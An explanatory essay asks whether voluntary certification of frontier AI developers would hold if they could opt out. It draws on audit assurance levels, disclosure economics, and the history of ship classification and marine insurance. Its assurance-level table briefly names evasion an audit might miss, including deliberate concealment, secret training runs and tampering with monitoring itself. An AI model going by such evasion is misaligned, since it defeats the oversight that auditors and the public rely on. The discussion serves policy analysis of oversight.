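# Would voluntary certification of frontier AI hold if developers could opt out?

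## Certification, opting out and who does what in shipping

Certification is a statement by an outside body, based on its own checks, that a product or firm meets a published standard. Would it hold if frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could opt out? The question is practical in December 2026 because developers submit to outside evaluation voluntarily and have a large say in its terms, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The White House accord of September also depends on developers' consent.

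Private certifiers have judged ships since the eighteenth century, and owners have long tried to avoid them or switch to more lenient ones.

Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation differ, and a developer can welcome one and refuse another, though people often treat the words as synonyms. An evaluation measures something, such as whether a model can write working attack code. An audit is broader. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines a company's records, technology and conduct, and tells others whether its claims are true and whether it meets the applicable standards. An audit may end in a long report with many reservations. A certificate reduces the result to a statement that the firm has met the standard. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a US government report on AI, accordingly treats independent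 evaluation as a prerequisite for certification. In accreditation, somebody approves the certifiers and can withdraw that approval. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to do this, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of US listed companies.

Certification becomes licensing when a government requires it before release. NTIA reported that some commenters strongly supported licensing high-risk models, while others feared that licences would protect large incumbents from newcomers. A voluntary scheme avoids that concern but lets developers opt out.

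Most outside work on frontier models has so far stopped short of certification. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes outsiders who confirm a company's tests, try different methods, or provide expertise the company lacks. The developer decides when to bring them in and how deep they go. The report also says that few organisations can do this work and that no technical standards exist for it, so a certifier would have little to certify against.

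### What a certificate could cover

A certificate for a single model is the easiest to picture. The certifier tests the model with its filters and settings and states that it met the standard. But developers change these products constantly, and a new tool or a looser filter can alter the risk even if the underlying model stays the same. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may also still do harm inside software that chains many of its actions together.

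A certificate for a developer's safety practices would cover the whole company, including who decides on releases, how it guards its models against theft and what it does after an incident. Brundage and colleagues favour this company-wide scope. A developer has many models at once, such as research versions, variants for particular customers and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit of the flagship alone can correctly find it well controlled and still miss a riskier model.

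The simplest requirement to agree on may be that a developer comply with its own published framework, since nobody has to negotiate a common standard. In this framework, the company says which dangers it watches for and how it will respond. But Brundage and colleagues observe that these frameworks often set a very high bar for what counts as unacceptable risk and tend to be vague about how well the safeguards work. Such a certificate therefore shows that a company did what it promised, but not whether the promise was adequate.

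Certificates also differ in how thorough the underlying audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support. They present their cost figures as rough estimates with very high uncertainty, and their dates for the upper levels assume early investment.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
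|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Feasible, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial view of the system's internals, training records, staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; secret training runs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
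| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

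The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-1 the auditor largely takes the company's word for what exists. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Auditors would expect to catch a large hidden training run only at AAL-3 and above, and even then only with a reliable account of how the company used its computing power.

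### Opting out, openly or behind a certificate

A developer can opt out openly by never joining a scheme or by leaving it. A firm with little to sell loses least by never joining. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritize external deployment, so customers have little influence over it. Leaving is more conspicuous, and the prospect of leaving can deter firms from joining. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the economic research, Dranove and Jin (2010) cite work on sellers who score well now but don't disclose their scores because they fear having to publish worse ones later.

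Other routes let the developer keep its certificate. One is certifier shopping, which means moving to a more lenient certifier to avoid repairs or changes that the current one requires. Dranove and Jin report a theoretical finding that competition among certifiers encourages this, especially when outsiders cannot see who applied where. In another, more troubling model in their review, published results flatter sellers who collect several opinions and show only the best, even if every certifier is unbiased.

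A developer can also narrow the scope of certification, for example by submitting its public chatbot but not a version with weaker safeguards that it built for one customer. It can also use its riskiest system only in-house, where a certificate for released products would not cover it, although a theft or an accident there could still harm outsiders. Neither of the assurance levels that the January 2026 paper described as feasible by mid-2026 would reliably expose a developer that tried to hide such a system.

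### When a firm stays in

Whether a firm stays certified comes down to a comparison of costs:

A + C ≤ L + I + M + R

The left side is what certification costs the firm, and the right side is what going without it would cost. All terms are expected amounts over the same period.

- A is the cost of the audit: the certifier's fee, staff time, and the risk that secrets leak.
- C is the cost of the changes that the certifier requires and of the delay they cause, including sales lost to a rival that releases first.
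- L is liability avoided: the damages the firm would expect to pay out of its own pocket without a certificate, less what it would expect to pay with one. A liability shield, meaning legal protection in damages suits for certified developers, would raise L directly.
- I is insurance saved: the difference in premiums, or the value of cover that an uncertified firm could not buy. Damages that an insurer would pay belong here and not in L, or the sum counts them twice.
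- M is profit from markets closed to the uncertified, whether a government or a large customer has closed them. Sales that the firm could replace elsewhere do not count.
- R is scrutiny and lost reputation avoided: the investigations, bad press and departing staff that refusal would bring.

In an invented example, an audit costs $1 million and the certifier requires a delay that would cost the firm $200 million in profit. The certificate saves the firm $40 million in liability and $10 million in insurance, opens markets worth $100 million and prevents $30 million in reputational damage. These benefits total $180 million, so the firm opts out. If another buyer, worth $25 million, also insisted on a certificate, the firm would stay. The audit fee hardly matters in either case. Expensive demands test whether a scheme binds its members, so a long membership list from a year without any is weak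 evidence that it does.

American hospitals show how a large M can arise without a legal mandate. Accreditation by a private commission is voluntary, but Dranove and Jin note that many insurers will not pay for treatment at a hospital that lacks it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of AI systems before buying them for health or defence. They also expect audits to help insurers price AI risks, which some have begun to exclude from their policies, and to give developers evidence of reasonable care if they are sued.

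The second condition is that the certificate must track safety. If every applicant passes, C falls to zero, nearly everyone stays in, and membership is no evidence of safety. The two conditions are in tension. If insurers and customers treat two certifiers' certificates as equal, the right side of the comparison is the same for both, and a firm that cares only about profit will pick the certifier that asks for less. Raising the penalty for having no certificate therefore makes both certification and shopping for a lenient certifier more attractive, unless somebody refuses to accept the lenient certifier's certificates. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

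Certifiers have reason to be lenient when the firms they judge also pay them. There is only partial support for the idea that reputation will keep them honest. In one model that Dranove and Jin review, credit-rating agencies stay honest only if a large share of their income comes from rating simple assets, where they have less to gain by cheating. In another, agencies inflate ratings more when more buyers take them at face value. Other professions treat a client that supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that a specialist in frontier AI could stay under such a limit with so few possible clients.

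### What buyers infer from silence

Economists have argued that good firms will certify voluntarily and that the rest will then have to follow. The argument starts from the problem certification is meant to solve, which is that buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, imagined used cars whose quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. Sellers value a car at its quality, buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, and only sellers know the quality of each car. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or below. These average 0.5 in quality and are worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where a careless developer can make the same safety claims as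 a careful one while spending less.

The outcome changes when buyers can verify what a seller says. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say as little as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says the box holds at least six, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because he would have said if it held seven. If he says nothing, they assume it is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number, even if he has no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them, provided that communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom called the buyer's best policy in this case "extreme skepticism".

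If five developers' safety is worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to customers and none is certified, customers pay each the average, 3. The best developer then gets certified and earns 5. The average of the others drops to 2.5, which gives the developer at 4 a reason to certify, and so on until only the worst is uncertified and everyone knows its safety is worth 1. If this worked for AI, refusing certification would hurt the developer that refused, through M and R.

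The chain breaks easily, for example if a certificate costs 1.1 in the same units. The developers at 5 and 4 still gain by certifying. The one at 3 would keep 1.9, against the 2 it gets by staying silent with the two below it, so it stays silent and they stay hidden. Economists have proved more generally that when disclosure is costly, only sellers above some threshold of quality disclose. A frontier developer faces delay and redesign as well as the fee, so the threshold could be high.

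Dranove and Jin list the other assumptions. Quality must run along a single scale, and sellers must know the quality of what they sell. Buyers must want the same things, be willing to pay something for every improvement, know what range of quality is on offer and draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Rivals must not act strategically toward each other.

Several of these assumptions look doubtful for frontier AI. A model may be hard to misuse but easy to steal, so safety has no single scale. Developers also do not fully understand the risks of their own systems. This matters because, as *Certification Design with Common Values* recounts, the economist Ronald Dye showed that when some sellers do not know their quality, those who know theirs is poor can pass for sellers who do not know. The assumption about payment may be the weakest. A firm that buys an AI model to draft contracts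 gains little from safeguards that protect strangers from a cyberattack, and may pay nothing for them.

Buyers may also pay no attention. Dranove and Jin point out that restaurants mostly kept their hygiene reports private until the law required them to publish, and diners ate there anyway. Hotz and Xiao (2009) show that a high-quality firm may keep quiet even when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers compare more closely and drive prices down. A whole industry may also prefer to avoid the subject. Cigarette makers had little wish to advertise that one brand was less deadly than another, since the comparison would have reminded smokers that all cigarettes were harmful.

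Refusing certification can be more costly for a developer if buyers treat the refusal as a bad sign, especially when those buyers are professionals with their own money at risk. But buyers' reactions are a weak basis for a scheme meant mainly to protect people who are not customers.

### Who does what in shipping

The owner of a tanker that carries oil between countries has overall responsibility for the ship's safety and upkeep. The owner picks a classification society, a private body that sets technical rules for ships and certifies those that meet them. The society's engineers review the plans, and its surveyors attend the construction and the sea trials. If the ship meets the rules, the society issues a certificate. The ship is then "in class" for as long as it passes periodic surveys.

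The certificate attests only that a ship complies with the classification society's own rules. *Classification societies*, a paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), states that it is not a warranty of safety or seaworthiness. Surveyors sample the parts most likely to have corroded or cracked, and between visits they depend on the owner to report damage. In this respect a ship survey resembles the lower AI assurance levels. More than 50 organisations offer some form of classification. IACS members class most of the world's trading tonnage, and IACS makes them comply with a common quality scheme, which gives it something of an accreditor's role.

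The flag state is the country where the ship is registered and whose law governs it. Treaties oblige it to ensure that its ships meet international rules on construction, equipment and pollution, and it issues or authorises the "statutory" certificates of compliance. Many flag states lack the staff to survey ships and delegate the work to classification societies. A society may therefore survey a ship for its owner under the society's own rules and for the flag state under the treaties, sometimes in a single survey. The main safety convention also requires ships to meet the rules of a recognised society or an equivalent national standard, so class is less voluntary than its private origins suggest. If an IACS member withdraws a ship's class, it tells the flag state, which generally cancels the statutory certificates for construction and equipment.

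The port state is the country whose port the tanker enters. Its officers read the certificates issued by the flag state and the society, and can also inspect the ship themselves and detain it. The owner chose the flag and the society but did not choose these officers.

The hull insurer covers damage to the ship. A P&I club, a mutual insurer that shipowners own together, covers their liability to others, such as for an oil spill. Both rely on the society's certificate as evidence of the ship's condition, and their policies usually make class a condition of cover. The cargo owner, who may never see the tanker, relies on the certificate and on the fact that insurers have accepted the ship.

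The flag state, the port state, the insurers and the cargo owner all rely on the work of one private body, the classification society. The National Academies' *Classification Societies*, a summary written with US offshore regulation in mind, calls these societies independent and trusted, and says they have no conflict of interest with the parties they serve. It also says their income comes from classification fees. The shipowner pays for the society's surveys, and an owner who dislikes the result can ask another society.

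## Lloyd's Register and unclassed ships, 1760 to 1890

Ship classification began as a service for insurers. Underwriters in eighteenth-century London did business at Edward Lloyd's coffee house, where each took a share of a ship's risk in return for part of the premium. They often knew little about the ship except what its owner told them. In 1760 they founded the Society for the Registry of Shipping, which employed surveyors to inspect ships and recorded the results in a book. The oldest surviving printed copy dates from 1764.

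Each ship received one grade for its hull and another for its equipment, such as rigging. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *18th century Register Books* lists the 1764 hull grades as A, E, I, O and U, from best to worst, and the equipment grades as good, middling and bad. By 1775 the numbers 1 to 4 had replaced the equipment words, so the best ships were graded "A1". The surveyors had no clearly defined rules to apply and were not always experts, according to the archive catalogue AIM25. An early grade therefore gave a surveyor's opinion of a ship and did not yet certify that it met a published standard.

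Subscribers to the book paid for the surveys, and owners paid nothing to have a ship included. Underwriters filled nearly all of the 11 seats on the governing committee. According to the University of Oxford's case study *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* (2019), at first only members of Lloyd's, the underwriters' association, could read the book, and a subscriber who showed it to an outsider risked a fine. This arrangement gave surveyors little reason to grade ships generously to please owners, but it also meant an owner might never see the grade that determined his premium.

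### Two registers, 1799 to 1834

The quarrel reached a crisis in 1797, when the Society changed its grading. A ship built in London could now stay in the first class for 13 years, but an identical ship built in another British port could stay for only eight. Good maintenance did not extend either term. Owners and builders in the northern ports were furious, and their allies formed a rival society that published its own register from 1799. People called the new register the Red Book and the underwriters' register the Green Book.

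In 1800 the Red Book had 125 subscribers and the Green Book 233. In 1801 the Red Book listed more ships, though most ships appeared in both. The underwriters reversed some of their changes and in 1810 cut their price to match their rival's. By 1829 they had lost about £500 a year for two decades. In 1833 the Green Book had 163 subscribers and the Red Book 75, and shipowners were using their own money to keep the Red Book in print.

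According to the University of Oxford study, competition made classification less accurate. Its evidence is contemporaries' complaints and falling sales, since nobody seems to have compared the grades with later wrecks. Each of the two books served one side of the trade, and readers came to distrust both. Owners did not pay either certifier for a grade, so the certifiers were not lowering their standards to win fees from owners.

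The two societies merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping. Eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners sat on its committee. The new book had 721 subscribers in its first year, three times as many as the old books combined had in 1833, although a price cut from ten guineas to three must explain some of the increase.

### Owners begin to pay

The new society surveyed every ship afresh. It first listed all British ships of 50 tons or more, then from 1839 dropped any that its surveyors had not seen since 1834, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books* explains. It also published rules for building ships, so a grade now meant that a ship met a standard its owner could read in advance.

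The society now received money from shipowners as well as readers. Samuel Plimsoll, a Member of Parliament who campaigned for sailors' safety, described the system in *Our Seamen* (1873). The founders had expected book sales and survey fees to cover the society's costs. Grades also unexpectedly raised ships' resale value, because investors who knew nothing about ships could now buy one with some confidence. Builders and owners began asking surveyors to supervise construction, at a shilling per ton. Ships built this way sold for more and cost less to insure. The society issued 271 certificates in 1837 and 1,206 in 1842.

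Lloyd's Register had some safeguards against favouring the owners who now paid it. It had no shareholders, and when fees brought in more than it needed, it raised salaries and then cut the fees. Merchants and underwriters held two-thirds of the committee's seats. The society paid its port surveyors £150 to £200 a year, when a skilled city worker earned about £50. It also barred them from investing in ships they inspected and moved them often between ports. The committee still worried that surveyors who lived among local shipbuilders might not stay impartial, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Local Knowledge Global Change* (2026).

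Owners also gained an alternative in 1862, when Liverpool underwriters started a register for iron ships after complaints that Lloyd's Register was slow to accept new materials. The Liverpool register let some shallower iron ships load more deeply than the Lloyd's rule did, but it required a larger safety margin for the deepest ships. Lloyd's Register absorbed it in 1885.

### The ships that stayed out

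Ships usually lost their class through age. A ship moved down through the grades, from carrying silk and tea on long voyages to carrying coal on short ones, until it qualified for none. Other ships had never had a class because their owners had built them as they liked. Plimsoll counted 25,892 ships on the British register around the start of 1872, of which 10,417 were in the Lloyd's book and 908 in Liverpool's. The other 14,567, or 56 per cent, were in neither.

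This figure overstates the problem. It includes passenger ships that government officers already surveyed, as well as yachts, fishing boats and river steamers. James Hall, a Newcastle shipowner who supported Plimsoll, said that many "unclassed" ships were classed by the French society Veritas. His own firm managed several large unclassed ships, and he knew owners of first-rate vessels who simply objected to Lloyd's. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that in August 1875 an MP asked for even an approximate number of unclassed seagoing merchant ships, and the minister responsible replied that he could not give one.

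Hall also knew of ships too decayed for even the lowest class. Their owners could not expect ordinary underwriters to insure them, so they formed mutual clubs in which members covered one another's losses. Members' contributions reached 25 or 30 per cent of the insured value a year, when the cheapest annual cover for a steamer at Lloyd's cost about 6 per cent. Plimsoll named seven clubs that had failed between 1864 and 1870. Underwriters had rightly treated the lack of a class as a sign of risk and had charged more or refused cover, but the ships kept sailing, some of them uninsured.

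Plimsoll described one case in which Lloyd's Register refused to certify a ship and its owners sent it to sea anyway. Lloyd's Register surveyed the ship in 1872 and refused to class it unless the owners repaired it. They declined and sent it across the Atlantic. The crew learned of its condition on the way down the Thames, refused to go on and were imprisoned. A second crew took the ship out and was never heard from again. Plimsoll withheld the names, so the story is hard to check, but sailors could go to prison for refusing to sail.

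### What the loss figures could prove

According to Hansard, Plimsoll put deaths at sea from 1868 to 1871 at 11,016 when he asked the Commons for a Royal Commission in March 1873. He also relied heavily on a Board of Trade statement that about half of the ships wrecked or damaged in British waters were "unseaworthy, over-laden, or ill-found" vessels of the collier class, which mostly carried coal along the coast.

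That statement does not show that bad ships caused half of the losses, because it counted casualties rather than the rate per voyage, and colliers were numerous and worked a dangerous coast. Another passage that Plimsoll reprinted gives a much lower estimate. Of 606 total wrecks on British shores in 1869, leaving out collisions, 74 (12 per cent) arose from defects in the ship or its equipment, including 45 (7 per cent) from outright unseaworthiness. These figures are biased downward, because a further 119 ships had foundered, and when a rotten ship sank with its crew, nobody was left to report the cause.

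None of these figures separates classed ships from unclassed ones. Without the number of each at sea, nobody could work out whether unclassed ships sank more often, let alone whether classification was the reason. Hall's evidence about premiums is better on this point because the clubs' members were paying for actual losses, but it covers only the worst part of the unclassed fleet.

### Why insurers did not stop them

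Plimsoll spent some 20 pages explaining why underwriters did not protect sailors by protecting their own money, as many people thought they would. He printed a steamer's £5,500 policy, which 45 underwriters had shared so that none stood to lose more than £150. One underwriter's book showed an average of 23 new risks a day, and all he could do to check them was look up each ship's class. If he later suspected fraud, the evidence had usually sunk with the ship. An underwriter who fought a claim also got a bad name among the brokers who brought him business. Hall's insurance company once won such a case but spent more than three times the disputed sum on lawyers.

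Insurance could make a wreck profitable. In one case, owners bought a ship for £7,500, declared it worth £13,000 and insured it for £10,000, which was £2,500 more than they had paid. It sank with everyone aboard, about 20 men.

The more an owner insures a ship for, the less he gains from repairing it. If a ship is worth V and is insured for S, its owner loses V − S when it sinks. A repair that lowers the chance of sinking by p is therefore worth p × (V − S) to him, leaving aside lost freight and any change in the premium. Suppose a £200 repair to the £7,500 ship would lower the chance of loss by ten percentage points. The repair is worth £750 to an uninsured owner, so he makes it. It is worth nothing to an owner insured for exactly £7,500. An owner insured for £10,000 would lose £250 in expected profit by making the repair, in addition to the £200 bill.

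Plimsoll wanted to limit insurance cover to two-thirds of a ship's value. In this example, the owner would then gain £250 from the repair, so he would make it. Joseph Samuda, a shipbuilder and MP, supported the same idea in the Commons debate. He noted that the Cunard line did not insure its ships and had lost only one in more than 20 years, while the Baltic trade was losing one steamer in every 100 voyages. But Cunard was also rich and had a reputation among passengers to protect, so its record can't be attributed to the lack of insurance alone.

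### For and against compulsory survey

Plimsoll proposed that government surveyors, or bodies they approved, inspect every merchant ship except those already in class. Newcastle's Chamber of Commerce made nearly the same proposal, asking for inspection of unclassed ships only. Government officers already surveyed passenger ships twice a year, and supporters argued that crews deserved no less. They also argued that it was better to stop a bad ship in port than to look for proof after it sank.

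Anthony Gibbs and Sons chartered the three or four hundred ships a year that carried guano from Peru's Chincha Islands, and wrecks were frequent. The firm then required a survey before and after loading, and the customs house would not clear a ship without the surveyor's certificate. One of the surveyors wrote to Plimsoll that no ship foundered in his four years there. He was praising his own work and gave no exact figures for the earlier period. But unlike Lloyd's Register, the scheme had a dominant customer that insisted on a certificate and an official who could keep a ship in port.

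Opponents said that a universal survey would cost £500,000 a year and need a huge number of surveyors. Plimsoll answered that fees would cover the cost and that 17 more surveyors would be enough. His estimate of 17 looks too low. Lloyd's Register used 41 full-time and 17 part-time surveyors for its 10,417 ships. At that ratio, the 9,170 ships that he thought needed early attention would have required about 36 full-time and 15 part-time surveyors, unless existing staff did much of the work or many of the ships were scrapped.

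A more serious objection was that inspection would relieve owners of responsibility. A Board of Trade official described a mine boiler that blew up three days after an inspector had praised it, and said people superstitiously believed that an inspected ship must be safe. He preferred to make negligent owners pay heavily. Plimsoll replied that owners had no responsibility to lose: "you can no more destroy it than you can steal a keyhole." Hall knew of no owner who had been held responsible for sending out an unseaworthy ship.

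The Royal Commission on Unseaworthy Ships sided largely with the official. Its final report of July 1874, as The Spectator summarised it, found that the government already had enough power to stop dangerous ships. The commissioners wanted unlimited liability for owners whose unseaworthy ships caused death or damage, unless the owners could prove they had used all reasonable means to keep the ships safe. They also wanted to void any contract limiting this liability. In effect, their proposals would have made neglect more expensive but left certification voluntary.

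### What Parliament added

An Act of 1871 made it an offence to send an unseaworthy ship to sea, but prosecutors struggled to find witnesses because the people who could have testified had often drowned. An Act of 1873 let the Board of Trade detain ships that it believed unsafe. By August 1875 its officers had found 515 ships unseaworthy and ordered 28 to be broken up, according to a question in Hansard. Since officers went looking for suspect ships, the number is a poor guide to the condition of the fleet as a whole, but it shows that hundreds of dangerous ships had been in use.

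The government put off further legislation in 1874 and withdrew its bill in July 1875, when Plimsoll lost his temper in the Commons. Public anger brought a temporary Act within weeks. The Merchant Shipping Act of 1876 made the powers to detain ships permanent and required owners to mark a load line on the hull to show how deeply the ship could be loaded. However, owners could choose where to put the line, so a reckless owner could comply and still overload the ship.

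Lloyd's Register had meanwhile gone further with the ships in its own book, threatening from 1874 to remove those that did not keep enough of their side above water. The owners of one steamer sued over the suspension of its class in 1878 and lost. According to the University of Oxford study, the judge held that the society's chief duty was to the public who relied on its classification, not to shipowners. But the society could do nothing about an overloaded ship that had no class to lose. In 1890 Parliament made load lines compulsory at a depth fixed under official rules, and authorised Lloyd's Register and two other bodies to assign them.

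By the early 1870s, underwriters' demand had brought more than 11,000 ships into class, although owners had no general legal duty to join. This demand was effective where a ship's grade changed its insurance price or its sale price. It failed to bring in worn-out colliers, because their owners would have had to pay for extensive repairs and could instead use an insurance club or go without cover. Parliament gave officials the power to keep these ships in port, and from 1890 it set a loading limit that applied whether or not a ship was classed, but it did not make the owners join a classification society.

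## What a ship loses when it loses its class

In Plimsoll's day, the owner of a ship without class could pay more for insurance, or go without it, and keep sailing. An owner who tried this today would lose much more. Suppose a 20-year-old dry bulk carrier of 30,000 gross tons (a measure of internal volume) is in class with an IACS member and carries grain between several countries. A surveyor finds badly corroded steel in the holds and sets a deadline for replacing it. The owner misses the deadline, and the society withdraws the ship's class.

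The owner cannot keep the withdrawal of class secret. The classification society tells the flag state and, according to IACS, publishes it, for instance on the society's website and on Equasis, a public database of ships. The flag state acts under law, usually by cancelling statutory certificates that the ship needs for international voyages. The owner's insurers, bank and customers act under contracts, and any of them could agree to an exception.

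### Insurance for the ship and its cargo

Many hull policies use the Institute Time Clauses, standard terms drafted by London underwriters. The 1983 and 1995 versions are both still in use, since The Swedish Club's *Mandatory Club Clauses for Hull and War* (2026) includes extra terms for each. Cefor's *Clause 4*, a commentary from the Nordic marine insurers' association, reproduces the 1983 wording. Under that wording, cover ends automatically if the classification society suspends or withdraws the ship's class, or if the class expires. A ship at sea keeps its cover until it reaches the next port. If an insured accident caused the loss of class, cover ends only if the ship leaves that port without the society's approval.

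A change of classification society also ends cover unless the underwriters agree to it in writing. An owner who wants to move to a more lenient society therefore needs their agreement to stay insured. The Nordic Marine Insurance Plan, the Scandinavian equivalent, also ends cover when a ship loses its class, but a change of society only lets the insurer cancel on 14 days' notice.

The 1995 version is stricter. Allen (1995) explained in *The Institute Time Clauses-Hulls 1/11/95* that cover also ends if a periodic survey falls overdue without an extension, and that the owner must complete on time any repair the society requires for seaworthiness. Under this wording, the bulk carrier's insurers could have treated its cover as ending on the missed repair date, or at the next port if it was at sea, without waiting for the society to withdraw class.

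The International Hull Clauses, which London underwriters issued in 2002 as a replacement, also ended cover automatically for either failure. In Mondaq's *The New International Hulls Clauses* (2003), the insurance lawyer Professor Merkin called this provision easy to breach, because even the rubber seals on hatch covers could count towards seaworthiness.

The grain's owner insures it separately. Under the International Underwriting Association's *Institute Classification Clause* (2001), the agreed premium applies only if an IACS member or associate classes the ship, with an exception for some coastal trade. The owner must promptly tell the insurers about any other ship so that they can set a new price. If the ship sinks before they set it, they may still pay, but only if cover would have been available on reasonable commercial terms. Cargo on most bulk carriers over ten years old costs extra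 to insure, whatever the ship's class. The grain's owner therefore has a good reason to avoid a ship that has lost its class, even though the grain can still be insured.

### Liability cover, the bank and the charterer

P&I clubs, which cover owners' liability to others, have more detailed requirements. The London P&I Club's *Class 5 P&I Rules & Clauses 2026/2027* (2026) require a ship to stay fully in class with a society the club approves, and the owner to give 30 days' notice before changing society. The owner must also tell the society about damage, complete the repairs it requires on time and keep the flag state's certificates valid. The club does not pay for liabilities that arise while the owner is breaching any of these conditions, unless a committee of members decides otherwise. It can also end the cover of an owner who discloses, or fails to disclose, a material change in the risk,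 and losing class would surely be one.

Some hull insurers also require the ship to have a mainstream liability insurer. Cefor's *Special Alteration of Risk Clause* (February 2026) requires both class with an IACS member and membership of a P&I club in the International Group, the association of the main clubs. If either changes, the hull insurer may end its own cover on seven days' notice.

If a bank has lent money against the ship, the mortgage typically requires the owner to keep the ship insured and in class. A breach usually lets the bank demand early repayment and, if the owner can't pay, seize and sell the ship. Banks can buy separate insurance in case the owner's policy fails. Allen expected the 1995 clauses to concern lenders because the clauses gave hull insurers more grounds for refusing a claim. An owner who has paid off the loan no longer has to meet these terms.

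Charterers, the firms that hire ships, often vet a ship before hiring it. IACS's *The Respective Roles of Classification Societies and Vetting Agencies* describes vetting as a private, voluntary system that oil companies set up and other charterers later adopted. Vetting staff work mostly from documents, including class records and inspectors' reports, and may check the ship again before each voyage. Each charterer applies its own criteria, so a ship can be in class and still fail vetting.

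Charterers also write legal requirements into their contracts. *Entry into force of the Bunkers Convention* (2008), which the P&I club Skuld sent to its members, includes a clause in which the owner promises to have the required pollution insurance certificates throughout the charter. An owner without a required certificate is in breach of contract as well as in trouble with port officials.

### Insurance certificates and access to ports

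Two treaties make insurance against oil pollution compulsory. The 1992 Civil Liability Convention, reprinted in the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), applies to ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk as cargo. It makes the owner liable for a spill even without fault, with a few exceptions such as war. The owner can normally limit this liability based on the ship's size, and must have insurance or a guarantee up to that limit. The limit is 4.51 million SDR (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 631 SDR for each further ton, with a maximum of 89.77 million SDR. A 30,000-ton tanker would need cover for about 20.3 million SDR (4.51 million + 25,000 × 631).

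The bulk carrier has no oil cargo, but it does carry fuel, so it falls under the *International Convention on Civil Liability for Bunker Oil Pollution Damage* (2001), or Bunkers Convention, which requires insurance for ships over 1,000 gross tons. Under both treaties, the insurer confirms the cover, and a government then issues a certificate that the ship must carry. The flag state normally issues the certificate, but any member state may do so if the flag state has not joined the treaty.

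Member states must also ensure that every ship above the threshold has this insurance when it enters or leaves their ports, wherever it is registered. An owner therefore gains nothing by registering a ship in a non-member state if it calls at member states' ports. British law forbids a ship over 1,000 tons to enter or leave a port without the insurance and the certificate, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 507 Amend 1* warns owners of the penalties. In Australia, officers may detain a ship if they have reasonable grounds to believe it has no valid certificate, according to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority's guidance, *Bunker certificates and Bunkers Convention*.

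The certificate shows that a ship has insurance, not that it is in class. Class matters indirectly, because the port requires insurance and the club that provides it requires class. The effect of losing class can also be delayed. An insurer that ends the cover early remains liable for pollution until three months after it notifies the authorities, unless they get the certificate back or issue a new one. The treaties allow any insurer that satisfies the issuing government, which has helped some tanker owners to replace the Western insurers that turned them away.

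The treaties also let people harmed by a spill claim directly from the insurer. The insurer can use the owner's defences and can argue that the owner caused the damage through wilful misconduct, but it can't refuse to pay because the owner broke the club's rules. Under the London club's ordinary liability cover, by contrast, the owner must pay a claim with its own money before the club reimburses it, so the victims of a bankrupt owner may get nothing from the club. For oil pollution, a club may have to pay for damage by an unclassed ship and then try to recover the money from the owner, so it is better off finding corroded steel before there is a spill.

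### Why clubs inspect their members' ships

Members of a P&I club pay for one another's accidents, so a careless owner raises costs for the rest. The twelve clubs in the International Group insure about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025).

The clubs also share their largest claims. The UK P&I Club's *Circular 22/25* (2025) sets out the terms for the insurance year that began in February 2026. The owner's club pays the first $10 million of a claim, and the twelve clubs share the next $90 million. Above $100 million, the Group has reinsurance, though its own reinsurance company keeps part of the risk. Total cover reaches $3.35 billion.

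Sharing claims gives every club an interest in the others' ships, but it also makes a bad ship cheaper for the club that insures it. Suppose a club pays 8 per cent of all shared claims and one of its ships causes $60 million of damage. The club pays the first $10 million and 8 per cent of the remaining $50 million, or $14 million in total. The other eleven clubs, which did not choose to insure the ship, pay the other $46 million.

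The Group partly corrects for this. According to the American Club's *International Group of P&I Associations*, each club's share of claims between $10 million and $50 million depends on its claims record as well as its tonnage and premium income. West P&I's *Report and Accounts 2026* (2026) put that club's share at a comparatively low 7.63 per cent because of its good recent record. A club that accepts bad ships can therefore expect to pay more in later years.

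Clubs can also check a ship's condition. The London P&I Club can read a ship's class records and send its own inspector at any time. If the inspector finds defects, the club can set a deadline for repairs, refuse to cover accidents that the defects cause, or end the ship's cover immediately. It can also reduce a payment if the owner took less care than a sensible uninsured owner would have. This rule addresses Plimsoll's complaint that insurance made repairs unprofitable, but the club can apply it only after the owner makes a claim.

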